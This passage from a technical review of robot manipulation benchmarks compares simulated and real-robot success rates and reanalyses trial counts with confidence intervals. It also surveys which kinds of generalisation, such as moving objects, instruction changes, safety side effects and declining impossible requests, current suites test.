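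The correlation across these eight pairs is about 0.87, and the better policy also scores higher in simulation on all three tasks where the real scores differ. But every simulated score is 6 to 20 points below the real one. The learned simulator's scores were slightly higher than the real ones, so no standard correction would work for every simulator.

The best evidence for realistic success rates comes from Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*. They replayed movements of a real arm in simulation and adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until the two arms followed nearly the same path. They then ran almost 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. They gave credit for partial progress, and the simulated scores were close to the real ones and strongly correlated with them. The policies also ranked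 in largely the same order in both, although three policies are too few to test a ranking thoroughly.

*X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. Because this correlation comes from a single model, it can reflect only which tasks are harder and can't show which policy is better. The benchmark's main results are for four other policies, which had further training before the test. The best of these succeeded in 53.9% of attempts in familiar conditions and 34.3% in new ones. The benchmark supplies simulated demonstrations for the further training, so it is unclear whether the correlation applies to these scores.

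A policy trained in a simulator can learn that simulator's quirks. *RoboLab* (2026) argues that training and testing in the same simulator encourages this and makes generalisation to the real world hard to assess. It proposes training on real recordings and using the simulator only for testing, as *GSWorld* and *REALM* do. LIBERO, MESA and THE COLOSSEUM all supply simulated demonstrations, so the close agreement between simulated and real results in *REALM* may not hold for them.

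### Do simulators identify the right weaknesses?

Pumacay and colleagues built real versions of four tasks from THE COLOSSEUM: putting a ring on a square peg, sliding a block, scooping with a spatula and setting up chess pieces. They 3D-printed the objects to match the simulated ones. They trained one PerAct policy on five real demonstrations per task and another in simulation, then tested each policy in three runs of 10 attempts per condition. Without changes to the environment, the two success rates differed by 6.67%.

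The average $R^2$ between simulated and real success rates, calculated separately for each kind of change, was 0.614. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one set of rates that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. For seven factors, including distractors and light colour, $R^2$ was between 0.74 and 0.94. For table texture, camera position and the colour of the handled object, it was between 0.46 and 0.52.

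These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each point is one run on one task, so a factor has at most 12 points, from four tasks and one kind of policy. $R^2$ can also be high when the change has no effect. If sliding a block is easy both in simulation and on the real robot, and placing a chess piece is hard in both, the scores will correlate under any table colour. To test whether the simulator reveals the same weaknesses as the real robot, one would have to compare how much each change lowers success in each setting.

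In the paper's real-robot tests, changing the handled object's colour lowered success by 82.6%, while changing its size raised success slightly. In simulation, over all 20 tasks, PerAct lost 30% to colour changes and 14% to size changes, so the order was the same but the amounts were very different.

Sedlacek and colleagues found strong correlations between simulated and real results under each of their five changes, which supports using their simulator to test a policy under those changes. All five were changes to the scene or the required movement. Their benchmark also changes the instruction in several ways, but they did not check those results against a real robot.

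### How much do Factor World's real trials support?

Xie and colleagues claim that the order of difficulty is consistent between Factor World and their real robot, but they ran only 12 real-robot trials per condition, two with each of six objects. They used two lighting conditions, two camera angles and three versions of every other change. The number of successes can be calculated from these trial counts and the published percentages. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which show the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well.

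| Change | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 65% to 99% |
| Background | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 75% to 96% |
| Lighting | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 64% to 93% |
| Distractors | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 65% to 90% |
| Table texture | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 37% to 68% |
| Camera angle | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 28% to 65% |
| Table texture and background | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 40% to 70% |
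| Table texture and distractors | 18 of 36 | 50.0% | 34% to 66% |

When only one factor changes, table texture and camera angle are each harder than background, lighting or distractors. For each of these six comparisons, Fisher's exact test gives a probability below 3% that chance would produce a difference this large. Texture and camera changes also differ from the unchanged condition, with probabilities of about 2% and 1% respectively.

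These results don't establish the order within each group. Backgrounds and distractors differ by three successes in 36, and camera angle and table texture are even harder to tell apart. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 unchanged trials. The data are consistent with new backgrounds doing anything from lowering the success rate by about 19 percentage points to raising it by about 25.

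Even these intervals are too narrow for predicting success in a new room. They are calculated as if the trials were independent, but all 36 table-texture trials used the same three patterns, and a fourth might be much easier or harder.

In simulation, too, table texture and camera position were harder than background, lighting and distractors. If the order on the real robot were random, the same two of the five factors would be hardest one time in ten, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive. Xie and colleagues note that new backgrounds were the easiest change on the real robot but harder than lighting and distractors in simulation, which they attribute to the variety of backgrounds in the real demonstrations. There were too few trials to show that backgrounds were really the easiest.

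The results for paired changes don't show whether changes compound either. Success should stay at about 53% if adding distractors to a new table texture does no extra harm, and fall to 46% if the losses multiply. The observed 50% is between the two and consistent with both.

Another real-robot test ranked the effects of these changes differently. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested VLAs trained on simulated data and found that distractors reduced performance the most and lighting the least. Distractors had little effect on Xie and colleagues' robot, perhaps because its demonstrations were varied.

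### What happens when the instruction changes on a real robot?

In their taxonomy paper, Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and a version of π0) on a real arm at a toy sink. The models had trained on BridgeData V2 and on 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Each model had five trials at each of the four original tasks and 55 changed ones, for a total of 885 trials. The table adds up the published counts for all three models.

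| What changed | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Distractors, or colour of the sink or plate | 100 of 165 | 61% |
| Object's position, size or shape, or table height | 114 of 240 | 48% |
| Requested action or destination | 16 of 60 | 27% |
| Instruction, with the same action required | 62 of 240 | 26% |
| Object, replaced by a new kind | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| Camera position | 8 of 60 | 13% |

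The models did badly when the instruction changed, even though they could already perform the movement. No model succeeded when the instruction called the carrot "the object that is on the counter". Results varied when the instruction used "lift" and "place" instead of the original verb. The models succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts with the carrot and knife, but only 3 of 30 with a pot and a plate.

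Rewording the instructions lowered success by 38 points here, compared with an average of 25 in LIBERO-Plus. This may be because each starting scene allowed two of the tasks, so the models couldn't choose the task from the scene alone. Models can tell the task from most of LIBERO's scenes, so its variants may well understate how much rewording would lower success in a room where the robot could do several things. The camera result fits LIBERO-Plus, where moving the camera was the most harmful change on average.

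The totals are more reliable than the results for single conditions. A model that succeeded three times out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

Gao and colleagues' second study used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, for harder tasks such as folding a dress. It covered 17 ordinary tasks and 68 changed ones in 390 trials, and measured partial progress. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA from Google DeepMind, consistently beat a diffusion policy and a version of π0. It also handled some changes on which the other two failed almost entirely, such as an instruction translated into another language. VLAs are therefore not inevitably weak on new instructions, but the model's training data are private, so we can't tell from this result why it did better.

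### Choosing which real tests to run

*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulators cannot replace real tests because they only approximate what happens when objects touch and their simulated sensors lack real noise and drift. It proposes sending identical kits of objects to laboratories around the world. Each group would test its own robot whenever it liked, and a central team would check and score the recorded results. This would make real tests easier to compare, but each attempt would still take time.

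In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of attempts by using earlier results to choose the next test. They varied an object's position on an 11 by 11 grid, with three table heights and three camera viewpoints. Each task had 723 or 804 usable arrangements.

The method starts with 30 randomly chosen tests. It then fits a surrogate model, which predicts the policy's score in every arrangement and how uncertain that prediction is. One of the surrogates, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar arrangements lead to similar scores. It measures the similarity of arrangements $x$ and $x'$ by

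$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$ and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. The model learns a length $\ell_i$ for each factor from the results. If $\ell_i$ is large, a change in that factor makes little difference to the predicted score.

The simplest rule is to test the most uncertain arrangement next, add the result and fit the model again. The rule that worked best uses several neural networks as the surrogate and chooses the arrangement $x$ with the highest value of

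$$H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H[y \mid x, \omega]\big]$$

Here $y$ is the score, $\omega$ stands for one of the networks, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. The difference is large where each network's prediction has little uncertainty but the predictions differ. Another test can resolve those differences, but it can't remove the randomness in the robot's behaviour.

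Liao and colleagues tested a π0 policy in every arrangement for three tasks, a total of 2,331 trials. They then simulated the selection using these results. With a limit of 100 trials, active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random selection to reach the same accuracy. The simulation assumes that the policy behaves the same way each time in a given arrangement, which they say matched their observations.

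A trial took about a minute, so the saving is 20 to 40 minutes per task. Some of this could be lost in practice, because the method doesn't account for the time needed to move the camera or change the table's height between tests. Random selection was also a strong baseline. Much of the saving over testing all 723 or 804 arrangements comes from using a surrogate model to predict results for the untested ones, which also works when the tests are chosen at random.

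In the complete set of real-robot trials, Liao and colleagues also found that the losses from separate changes roughly added up. If each of two changes alone lowers the original score by 40%, together they would leave about 20% of it, whereas multiplying the two remaining shares would give 36%. This result is closer to the compounding in LIBERO-Plus than to Factor World's finding that most pairs of changes do no extra harm.

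Object position mattered most, followed closely by camera viewpoint, and table height mattered least. As in Factor World, this order holds only for the sizes of change tested. The new object positions were about 6 inches from the demonstrated ones and the new camera viewpoint was about 2.5 feet away, while the new table height differed by only an inch.

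## Which kinds of generalisation are measured, and which are missed?

Most benchmarks don't alter the scene once an attempt has begun, so they don't measure how a robot responds if, for example, someone slides a salamander's tank along the shelf while the robot is reaching for the lid. Finding such gaps requires a list of the ways a task can change.

### Sorting the changes

The taxonomy of Gao and colleagues distinguishes visual, semantic and behavioural changes. Here are four changes for a robot that has learned to water a fern:

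| Change | Visual (new starting image)? | Semantic (new instruction)? | Behavioural (new behaviour)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fern's pot is blue instead of red | Yes | No | No |
| The owner says "give the fern a drink" | No | Yes | No |
| The metal watering can is full instead of half full | No | No | Yes |
| The owner asks the robot to water a new cactus instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full can is purely behavioural because the robot can't see the water but has to grip harder and tilt less.

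Gao and colleagues divide the possible changes into 22 axes, such as camera viewpoint and action verbs. They consider only short tasks, so no axis covers longer sequences of steps. The axes also omit the number of objects the robot must handle and scenes that change midway. A sliding tank fits their definition of a behavioural change, but the two purely behavioural axes cover only hidden properties such as mass, friction and temperature.

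### What the main suites cover

Published comparisons of benchmarks can disagree. Gao and colleagues say CALVIN covers seven of their axes of generalisation, while Wilcox and colleagues list no CALVIN test outside the training conditions. The likely reason is that a property can vary in a benchmark even when the policy has seen all the test values in training.

The table below counts a change only if the demonstrations did not include the test values, so ordinary shifts in starting position don't count. "Yes" means that the suite tests the change separately, and "part" means that it tests the change only together with others or only in a few tasks. "Looks" includes lighting and distractors, and "number" means the number of objects to handle. Objects move during the attempt in the last two suites, DynaBench (*One Hand Watches The Other*, von Hartz, Valada and Boedecker, 2026) and LIBERO-Dynamic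 (*LIBERO-Dynamic*, Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| Suite | Looks | Camera | Position | Number | Hidden physics | Wording | New object | New combination | New movement | Mid-episode change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICAL | yes | – | yes | part | yes | – | yes | part | – | – |
| Factor World | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| THE COLOSSEUM | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | part | – | – | – |
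| LIBERO-PRO | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | part | yes | part | – |
| LIBERO-Plus | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| VIMA-Bench | part | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | part | – |
| GemBench | part | – | – | part | – | – | yes | yes | part | – |
| AGNOSTOS | – | – | – | – | – | – | part | yes | part | – |
| MESA | part | – | yes | part | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| DynaBench | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
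| LIBERO-Dynamic | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

Ordinary LIBERO would have an empty row. Procgen and CALVIN change looks and layout together, so they would get "part" for both.

Eight of the 11 suites change how the scene looks, and seven introduce new objects. Some of the appearance tests may be redundant. When Gao and colleagues compared VLAs on a real robot, scores on different visual axes had an average correlation of 0.84 across models. The average between semantic axes was −0.07, so a good score with new verbs is little evidence that a model understands "the orange object". The comparison covered only a few models, so these figures are rough.

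No suite has been shown to fully test generalisation to new movements, partly because it is hard to establish that a task needs a new movement. The USB stick task in AGNOSTOS is one example of this difficulty.

### Number and hidden physics

No suite in the table changes the number of objects alone. MAGICAL's CountPlus variant changes the number of objects along with their colours, shapes and positions. MESA requires two objects where the demonstrations had one, which also makes the task longer.

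A cleaner test would be to demonstrate MatchRegions with two blue blocks and then remove one. This adds no steps, so task length could not explain a failure. A robot that had learned to push in every blue block would stop after one, while a robot that had learned to push in two blocks might also push in a red one.

MAGICAL randomised friction and motor strength four years before THE COLOSSEUM, which Pumacay and colleagues call the first benchmark of its kind to change physical properties. Neither is a demanding test. Toyer and colleagues describe MAGICAL's changes as subtle, and THE COLOSSEUM draws its friction coefficients from a narrow range, 0.75 to 1. No suite in the table tests fragility, another hidden property on Gao and colleagues' list, so a robot that has practised on plastic cups could break a glass cup of the same shape without losing points on these benchmarks.

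### Scenes that change while the robot works

DynaBench builds on RLBench, a collection of tasks that THE COLOSSEUM also uses. For each episode, the software samples two arrangements of the objects and checks that the robot could do the task in either. The episode starts in one arrangement, and then the objects glide or jump to the other.

Von Hartz and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations in which objects moved only when the robot moved them. They ran each policy 200 times per condition on four tasks: stacking wine, placing cups, opening a microwave and wiping a desk. The table gives average success rates for three of the methods.

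| Method | Demonstrations per task | Still scene | Gliding objects | Jumping objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDiGaP | 5 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion policy | 100 | 58.3% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| DynaMAC | 5 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

MiDiGaP plans its movements relative to the objects but assumes that they stay where they were at the start, which explains its scores of zero when they move during the task. The diffusion policy keeps using their current positions, so moving them makes almost no difference to its results. Tests in still scenes miss this weakness, because MiDiGaP scores 99.0% there, far above the diffusion policy.

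DynaMAC, the paper's own method, also tracks the objects, but it has to know when to stop. Once the hand holds a mug, the mug goes wherever the hand goes, so the mug can no longer guide the hand. To detect this, DynaMAC measures how much the hand's pose relative to the object varies across the demonstrations:

$$M_t = \left(\det \Sigma_t\right)^{1/(2d)}$$

Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of that relative pose at time $t$, and $d = 6$ is the number of position and rotation values. $M_t$ is roughly a typical deviation, and it falls almost to zero during a grip. DynaMAC stops using the object as a guide when $M_t$ falls below a threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to about a millimetre.

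All these simulated policies received the objects' true positions from the simulator, and none was a VLA. On a real two-armed robot that estimated positions from a camera, DynaMAC still succeeded in 88% to 96% of the 25 attempts under each of four kinds of disturbance.

LIBERO-Dynamic tests vision-language-action models (VLAs) on moving objects. Ren and colleagues put the target objects of 40 LIBERO tasks on invisible moving platforms. The simulation also keeps running while the policy computes its next actions, whereas most benchmarks pause it. π0.5 takes 60 milliseconds to compute them, which the benchmark rounds up to 100. At the highest speed, 9 centimetres per second, the object moves 9 millimetres in those 100 milliseconds.

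π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% with still objects to 57.8% with moving ones, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 27.3%. These scores depend on settings as well as on the policy. With a slower implementation of π0.5, success ranged from 0% to 48.4% depending on how many predicted actions the robot could use before replanning. Ren and colleagues chose the best setting for each model using the test episodes themselves, so the reported scores are somewhat flattering.

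Researchers are filling this gap quickly. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 35 tasks with moving targets and more than 110,000 demonstrations. The benchmark in *DynamicVLA* (2026) includes abrupt changes of direction.

### Did the robot understand the demonstration?

Few benchmarks besides MAGICAL test whether a robot has inferred the purpose of an ambiguous demonstration. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this by having a robot watch a video of a person doing a task and then act in its own scene. The scenes match at Level 0. Level 1 moves the objects, Level 2 swaps an object for another of the same kind, and Level 3 swaps it for one that works differently. For example, the person may fill a cup from a teapot when the robot has only a tap.

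Zhou, Cai and colleagues tested four models on a real robot after training them further on 10 demonstrations per task. Average success, as judged by people, was 42% at Levels 0 and 1, 39% at Level 2 and 29% at Level 3. They describe a collapse at Level 3, but most of the drop from Level 2 comes from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%. The other three fell from an average of 33% to 29%. The further training apparently included demonstrations at every level, so the models may have learned some substitutions instead of inferring them. Without that training, no model succeeded in more than 13% of simulated attempts at new tasks.

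The benchmark's success criterion also depends on an assumption about what the person meant. Someone who pours from a teapot may want tea, in which case a robot that serves a cup of tap water has failed. Scoring a robot's interpretation of an ambiguous demonstration fairly requires knowing how people interpret it. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* reports a survey of such interpretations, in which participants saw one clip and then three clips of each of 35 deliberately ambiguous behaviours, and wrote down the explanation they thought most likely.

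When people disagree about a demonstration, the best response may be to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the example of a robot that cannot tell whether its distance from a laptop matters or the demonstrator just paid no attention to it. The robot names the uncertain feature and requests another demonstration, but none of the suites in the table gives credit for asking.

### What a success rate hides

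A robot scores zero if it drops the right bottle or delivers the wrong one. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether the robot needs a better grip or needs to make better use of its instruction. MESA's language-following rate detects the wrong delivery but not the dropped bottle.

A robot can also reach the goal incorrectly or unsafely. *RoboInF* (2026) starts from the same scene with a revised instruction and checks both whether the robot changes its procedure as requested and whether it reaches the goal. In robot navigation, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) counts collisions on the way to the destination, which the usual scores leave out.

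*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures harmful side effects when robot arms perform ordinary LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks. An attempt counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot presses on something with more than 200 newtons, moves an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres or tilts what it carries by more than 15 degrees. The software drops a rule when the task requires breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

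Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of LIBERO attempts, yet 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one rule. More successful policies aren't always safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA on LIBERO, but 72.0% of its attempts were safe, compared with 77.4% of OpenVLA's.

How alarming this is depends on the thresholds. Fan and colleagues also rate how badly an attempt breaks a rule:

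$$\text{severity} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{excess over the limit}}{\text{severe level} - \text{limit}}\right)$$

The severe level for force is 400 newtons, so a push of 201 newtons gets a severity of 0.005 and a push of 500 newtons gets 1. The severe level for moving another object is 10 millimetres, so nudging a salt shaker by a centimetre gets the same rating as hitting a cupboard with 500 newtons. The share of unsafe attempts therefore shows that success rates miss side effects, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the attempts would have caused damage. Fan and colleagues used the standard tasks, so their results don't show whether side effects become more common in changed scenes.

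### Can a policy tell that it should not act?

If someone asks a robot for a bottle that isn't there, the robot should stay still or say so. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on LIBERO's Goal suite. They counted a policy as holding still only if it touched nothing, completed no task and moved the robot's hand less than 5 centimetres.

Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction, and every policy moved in all 200 of its attempts. π0.5 completed some task in 94% of its attempts. Two versions of GR00T also received impossible requests, such as "paint the cabinet red". Both moved every time, and they completed a task they hadn't been asked to do in 61% and 73% of attempts. The instruction still affected which task they did, since they completed another possible task in the scene in 92% and 96% of attempts when asked to.

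The training data explain this well. Behavioural cloning pairs every instruction with a demonstrated movement, and some datasets leave out the moments when the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues added examples in which the instruction was empty or meaningless and the correct action was to stay still. The retrained policies learned to recognise such instructions and no longer completed tasks when they received them. But they had not learned to check whether a request was possible, and when one named an absent object, they still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of attempts.

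*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) covers more reasons to decline a request, including contradictory instructions, abilities the robot lacks and false assumptions about the scene. It tests the judgement of vision-language models, which could check each request before a robot policy receives it.

### Narrow tests or broad ones?

A narrow test, such as the Labyrinth mazes of Gavenski and Rodrigues, makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure. A low score on a broad test is hard to explain, but a broad test gives a better idea of how a robot will perform in a home, where the curtains, the camera and the objects may all change. SAM2Act, for example, did much worse under all of THE COLOSSEUM's changes together than its scores under single changes would have led one to expect.

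Wilcox and colleagues favour controlled tests, citing an experiment in which they added demonstrations of 736 further tasks to MESA's training data and saw negligible gains. But that experiment compares training data, not ways of testing. One gain was also sizeable, as π0's success with objects in new places rose from 42.2% to 54.4%.

One suite could serve both purposes if it changed factors at random and recorded every value. Suppose there are ten possible changes and enough time for 2,000 attempts. Testing every combination would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ conditions, with about two attempts each. Testing each change alone, plus the unchanged scene, leaves about 182 attempts per condition. If $p$ is the success rate, the standard error of the difference between groups of $n_1$ and $n_0$ attempts is

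$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 182 attempts in each group, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. If each change instead has a 20% chance of appearing in any attempt, about 400 attempts include new lighting and 1,600 don't, and the standard error for the effect of lighting falls to 2.8 points. The same 2,000 attempts give equally precise estimates for the other nine changes, and they include many combinations of changes.

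The estimated effect of new lighting is an average over scenes that may also include other changes, so it can differ from the effect of new lighting in an otherwise familiar room. Each change also has to be rare enough for the policy to succeed fairly often. If five of the ten changes appeared at once, many policies would fail almost every time, and the scores would show little about the effect of any one change.

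Much of the software needed for broader tests already exists. MESA's task generator can also vary textures, camera position and the robot itself, although the published benchmark doesn't vary them. DynaBench and THE COLOSSEUM both extend RLBench, so researchers could combine moving objects with new colours and lighting in one test.
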